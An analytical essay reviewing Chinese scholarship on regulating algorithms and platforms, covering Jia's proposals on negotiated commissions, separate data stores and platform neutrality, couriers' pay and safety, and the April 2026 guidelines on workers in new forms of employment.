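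Crime-risk scores have a similar flaw. If a court detains someone because of a high score, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended on release. This is a serious problem for Jia, Zhao and Fu, who use these scores as one of their cases, because more rounds of feedback would not help. Regulators would need evidence that the program did not produce, for example from courts that decided similar cases without the scores.

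More generally, Zhang and Li doubt "algorithmic rationality", the belief that enough data and computation will yield certain knowledge. Data leave out whatever people cannot measure, models simplify, and a statistical pattern across a population may not hold for an individual. They also think the values at stake conflict. For instance, publishing how a program works helps people challenge it but also helps them game it.

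Their answer partly resembles Jia's, since they too call for collective learning. But they want ordinary people affected by an algorithm to help decide whether and where officials use it, because they see such decisions as political, however technical they look. Peer review among experts would not satisfy them. They admit that they have not worked out how people with little knowledge or influence could take part effectively, and the survey suggests that this problem is large.

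### Could companies and users manage without the regulator?

The economist Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式 AI治理*, puts less weight on officials than Jia does. Jiang argues that regulators understand particular situations far less well than the people in them, and that technology changes faster than laws can be made. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on it. Jiang therefore proposes "distributed governance", in which companies, users and technical bodies form many overlapping groups, each with shared rules and technical means of checking that members follow them.

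The best example concerns Yuanbao, an AI assistant from Tencent. In early 2025 its new terms gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable and free right to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, and although the government said nothing, Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March. By the end it had promised that, by default, it would not use the content to improve its models.

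A regulator could not easily have acted that fast. But in that case anyone could read the terms, and users could switch to a rival assistant in minutes. People who are charged a higher price or given a worse credit score may never learn that an algorithm was involved, and a defendant cannot choose which software the court uses. Competition and reputation offer little protection in these cases, where automated decisions do the most harm to individuals.

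Jiang still wants the state to punish grave misuse, protect people who lose out, set stricter controls in fields such as finance and the military, and make openness compulsory, including access to platform data for public bodies or selected researchers. Without compulsory openness, outsiders could not detect many of the problems they are supposed to correct. Jia's peer reviewers would need the same access, which filing does not provide.

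## What does he propose for platforms and the people who work through them?

In the 2022 article on how platforms divide income, Jia proposes that regulators make platforms negotiate the fees they charge, encourage technology that stores users' data apart from the services that use it, and require platforms to treat the businesses that depend on them equally. Of the three, the negotiation proposal matters most to couriers. Its main weakness is that the platform holds nearly all the information.

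### From volunteers to platforms

Jia starts his account before platforms, with open-source software and Wikipedia, which large numbers of scattered people built together. He regards this "peer production" as the most advanced form of production in the digital age. He takes his sense of "most advanced" from the legal scholar Tamara Lothian, who uses it for the form that does most to release human creativity, even if another gets more output from the same inputs. He cites his 2021 essay, "Can algorithms be neutral?", for the view that peer production was an inexhaustible source of innovation online.

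But self-organised communities argue and change course, so they struggle to supply a dependable commercial service. Platforms solved this by keeping the many independent contributors but directing them centrally. They matched users with each other, managed the work and controlled the output. A courier, for example, may choose when to log in, but the company assigns the orders, times the trips and sets the pay. Martin Kenney, an American scholar who has also written with Jia, calls people in a similar position "platform-dependent entrepreneurs".

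### One delivery platform, three mechanisms

Jia describes three mechanisms by which platforms affect income. An imaginary delivery platform, with invented figures, illustrates them.

He calls the power to set commissions and fees "monetisation". Suppose a diner pays 35 yuan for a meal and 5 yuan for delivery. The platform collects the delivery fee and a 7 yuan commission from the restaurant, pays the courier 6 yuan and keeps 6 yuan. If it raises the commission to 9 yuan and cuts the delivery fee to 3 yuan, it still keeps 6 yuan. The restaurant would lose nothing if it could add 2 yuan to its menu price, but Jia follows the economist Jean Tirole in arguing that platforms have power because sellers can't pass on the whole fee, which lets the platform decide which side pays. The platform could also cut the courier's pay to 5 yuan and keep the difference.

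"Datafication" affects competition between platforms. Over millions of orders, a food delivery company learns how long each kitchen takes and when each district is busy. A new rival without these records gives less accurate delivery times, attracts fewer diners and so collects less data. Investors also value companies partly by what their data might earn. Jia blames the original design of the web, which did not separate data from the pages and programs that used them. As a result, each company kept its own users' records. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, calls the result "data silos".

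Workers supply much of this data. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong (2026) studied ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four Chinese cities and found that ride-hailing drivers "nurture" their accounts, working to keep up their standing with the algorithm. The platform absorbs the data and experience they build up, but their pay doesn't keep pace with their effort.

In Jia's third mechanism, "ecosystem-building", a platform gains influence over other industries by controlling a resource they need. If the delivery platform also ran a popular payment system, it could lend to restaurants, buy a stake in a grocery chain and influence how much businesses in both industries earn. Jia and Kenney found that American platforms tend to expand within one line of business, as Google did with its operating system and app store. Alibaba and Tencent instead expanded from mobile payments into shopping,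 transport and local services.

### How much of this is rent?

These mechanisms are plausible, but Jia has little evidence of how much they increase inequality. He cites commissions of 15–30% or more at companies such as Uber and Apple, which show that platforms can charge a lot but not whether the service is worth it. He also borrows Kenney's pyramid, which has owners and investors at the top, followed by star producers, ordinary workers and users. Each group is larger than the one above and gets a smaller share of the income.

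Jia takes his pay figures from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who reported that American chief executives' pay rose from 46 to 331 times that of workers over about 20 years. Those figures cover American companies in general, but Jia infers that platforms are probably similar because digital companies have grown so quickly. He acknowledges that China lacks systematic evidence on whether platforms have widened social divisions. A ratio of executives' pay to employees' pay would also leave out the many couriers and drivers who are not employees.

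The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Guy Standing go further and call the platform economy a "rentier economy", in which companies profit more from controlling things than from producing them. Jia replies that a rent collector in their sense controls a scarce resource, sets prices alone and holds its users captive. He argues that many platforms do not meet all three conditions. The ride-hailing company Didi leads its market but competes with taxis and other services, so its commission may be a market price rather than rent. Still, he accepts that a platform collects something like rent when its share comes from controlling data or a key resource.

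He finds a deeper version of the criticism in the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who argues that platforms privatise a commons. Friendships on a social network and the search habits of millions of people have value because everyone contributes to them. Jia thinks Žižek overlooks the need to reward innovators, and points to intellectual property law, which grants a monopoly for a limited time. Jia leaves open how large a share a platform deserves.

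A company can compete for passengers and still have great power over drivers, so the Didi example is less reassuring than it looks. Food delivery fits the critics' description better. Meituan and Ele.me held almost 98% of the Chinese market in 2022, according to Sheehan and Du's *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (2022). Su Jianning, Feng Xiliang and Zhan Jing argue that platforms, workers and consumers should share the gains, but that monopoly has turned them into one-sided "monopoly arbitrage". In *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), the labour group China Labour Bulletin calls 2009–2016 a "golden period" for couriers' rights and 2017–2021 a time of mergers and monopoly that squeezed them.

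Couriers' pay also fell. Huang Hao (2020), an accounting scholar in Hong Kong, reports that they could at first earn more than 10,000 yuan a month but later averaged nearly 6,000. Monopoly may not fully explain the drop, since Huang also describes a large inflow of new couriers. JD.com's entry into food delivery in 2025 supports Jia's point that even dominant platforms can face new rivals.

### Taking the data out of platforms

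The GDPR gives people a right to move their data from one service to another. Jia thinks this doesn't go far enough, because in practice companies standardise the connections between their systems but keep control of the data, and they still have a strong incentive to collect more.

He prefers the approach of Solid, an open-source project that Berners-Lee started. Each user's data sit in a separate store, and an app needs the user's permission to read them. A diner could let a new delivery app use years of past orders, and the established platform would lose the advantage of having that history. Companies would then have to compete on service. Jia wants the government to support such designs through its purchasing and research funding. He acknowledges that an app could copy the data while it has access, and suggests heavy fines for companies that do this.

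Fines would work only if someone could detect the copying, which happens on the company's own servers. Solid also works better for personal records than for what a platform learns by combining everyone's records. A rival could learn little from one diner's order history about how slow a kitchen is on Friday nights, so it would still need permission from thousands of people. A delivery also involves a diner, a restaurant and a courier, and Jia does not explain whose store should hold the record or whose permission an app would need.

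By 2025 no large consumer platform had rebuilt its service around Solid. One of the main adopters was the government of Flanders, a region of Belgium.

### Equal treatment on the platform

Jia models platform neutrality on "network neutrality", the rule that telecoms operators must treat all internet traffic alike. He argues that a platform is often both referee and player. Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells books on it, so it can use other sellers' data to plan its own sales. A delivery platform that opened its own kitchen could list that kitchen first.

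The economists Qi Yudong, Cai Chengwei and Zhang Xinggang also count "non-neutral ranking" among the ways platforms harm consumers. But any ranking favours someone, so a regulator needs a test of unfair favour. One option is to run the ranking again with ownership hidden and see whether the platform's own kitchen drops. This would miss a formula that rewards a feature only the platform's kitchens have. Jia leaves the method of supervising neutrality to future reformers, and acknowledges that the task will be especially hard in China, where the largest platforms own shares in many of the businesses that depend on them.

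He cites Articles 12 to 16 of China's February 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms as a step towards neutrality. Those articles mainly cover other abuses, such as unfair prices, refusal to deal and tied sales. Article 17, on differential treatment, is closer to what he wants. All of them apply only to dominant companies. The European Union went further in its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which bans the largest platforms from ranking their own products above rivals'. China's regulators had meanwhile dropped an express ban on self-preferencing from the Recommendation Provisions.

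### Negotiation in place of price control

Jia recommends procedural regulation of commissions and fees. Officials would require platforms to negotiate these with the people who depend on them, but would not regulate the amounts because platforms differ so much. He argues that a platform's value comes from the company's investment, the work of its participants and the commons that grows as more people join. Since the company supplies only part of this value, it should not set the price alone.

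This is a good argument for giving participants a say, but it gives negotiators no way to work out what each side contributed. The result will probably depend on which side would lose less by walking away. The people who created the commons may not be part of the negotiations.

Jia's main example is an Australian law of February 2021, which required social media and search companies to negotiate with news publishers over advertising income. He says little about what would make a platform agree. Under the law, if talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. This applied only to platforms that the government designated, and Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers before it designated any. In March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals. That December the government proposed a charge on large platforms, which they could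 reduce by paying publishers.

The deals suggest that negotiation can secure payments when it is backed by a credible threat. Meta could leave because it didn't need news much, as it had shown by blocking news in Australia for several days in 2021. A delivery company needs couriers as a group but can easily do without any one of them, so couriers need to act together.

Jia's Chinese examples depend on the official unions. In July 2021 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions called for negotiation over piece rates, commissions and workloads. JD.com held a collective consultation meeting, and Meituan held a series of talks about its algorithm. Jia reports these talks but not what workers gained from them. Two years later China Labour Bulletin found that the official unions were still making only token efforts and that companies were responding passively to regulation that had come late.

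### What changed couriers' conditions

Public anger had more effect. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers Trapped in the System", based on dozens of interviews. Couriers described time limits so short that they sped and ran red lights to avoid fines, and routes that sent them against traffic or through walls. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) adds that the industry's average delivery time had fallen by ten minutes in three years. In Shanghai alone, 117 road accidents involving parcel and food couriers killed nine people and injured 134 in 2017.

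The companies replied within a day. Meituan gave couriers eight minutes of flexible time, and Ele.me let customers offer to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem to customers. In January 2021 an Ele.me courier set himself on fire in a protest over 5,000 yuan in unpaid wages. When couriers tried to organise strikes, police detained them.

That July seven government bodies told delivery platforms to set targets with a "moderate" algorithm and looser time limits instead of the "strictest algorithm". They also told platforms to ensure that couriers earned at least the minimum wage. Article 20 of the Recommendation Provisions, which covers workers, came later. Meituan reported in its registry entry that it shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times. An employee at one of the two companies told Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms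 had become a top engineering priority.

This evidence comes mostly from the companies, and showing customers a longer delivery estimate doesn't prove that couriers are safer. Still, it suggests that public pressure and direct instructions changed what the companies did. Nobody had to negotiate over whether couriers should have time to stop at red lights. Jia advises against setting prices, but that would still allow rules such as one giving couriers this time. Such rules are important because pedestrians have no say in deals between couriers and a platform.

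### Bargaining without the data

Pay is harder to regulate directly, and the company's control of data undermines negotiation over it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that couriers win a minimum of 6 yuan per order and complete four orders an hour, earning 24 yuan. If the platform then assigns longer trips and couriers manage only three orders an hour, their hourly earnings fall to 18 yuan, even though the company has kept the agreement. Each courier knows about their own trips, but only the company can see whether trips have become longer for everyone.

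Couriers may have no common rate to negotiate. The Financial Times' *Dynamic wages make work a gamble* describes delivery pay in which "the fee for each order is unique" and depends on factors such as distance, location and the time of day. Couriers comparing earnings would struggle to tell whether a difference came from a pay cut or a different mix of orders.

Algorithms can also make it harder for workers to organise. In *‘You can’t pick up a phone and talk to someone’*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, Walker, Fleming and Berti (2021) argue that management by algorithm helps explain why gig workers so rarely protest together. In *Odds Stacked Against Workers*, Chen and van Doorn (2021) found from fieldwork in Beijing and New York that delivery companies use data-based games to persuade couriers to log in and keep working. Qi Hao and Tian Xun argue that the threat of being shut out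 of a platform also keeps workers subordinate.

Negotiation could still be useful, but couriers would need more than a meeting. A union would need records of pay, distance and waiting time across the whole workforce, advance notice of changes and an independent arbitrator. The legal scholar Tian Silu (2022) asks for part of this, proposing that workers know about the algorithms and can have them explained, and that there be limits on using algorithms to break up solidarity.

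Jia's data proposal could also help, though he presents it as a way to increase competition between platforms. If couriers kept their own trip records, a union could pool them to check whether an agreed rate had raised hourly pay. The union would see the algorithm's results but not its rules, though the results may be enough for negotiating pay.

### The April 2026 guidelines

In April 2026 the Chinese leadership moved closer to Jia's position on negotiation. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published guidelines on workers in "new forms of employment", who number 84 million according to Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights in new occupations* (2026). The guidelines give these workers a right to know about, take part in and choose the rules of the algorithms that direct them. They also call for regular consultation on important matters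 and for telling workers the results. Article 20 had given workers no role in designing the algorithms.

Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) reported that platforms must now set income distribution, prices and estimated task times in consultation with unions and workers' representatives. The Chinese text, which China Information News (2026) printed in full, is weaker and tells officials to urge companies to "listen fully" to these groups. A company could listen, change nothing and still comply, because the guidelines require no agreement and name no arbitrator.

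The guidelines also instruct officials to act against unreasonable commissions and the unfair distribution of traffic, meaning the visibility or customers that a platform directs to those who depend on it. The instruction on traffic resembles platform neutrality. The one on commissions requires officials to judge whether a price is reasonable, which Jia wanted to leave mainly to negotiation. The guidelines include nothing like storing data outside the platforms.

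The document also provides for political control of these workers. In the translation by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, the goals for 2027 include "full coverage" of them by Party organisations, and officials are to guide them to "listen to and follow the Party". Couriers thus gain a voice through bodies that the Party controls, while independent organisers risk detention. The guidelines also call for regular checks on how algorithms work and what results they produce, but do not require companies to share the findings, which would give unions much of the evidence they need to bargain.
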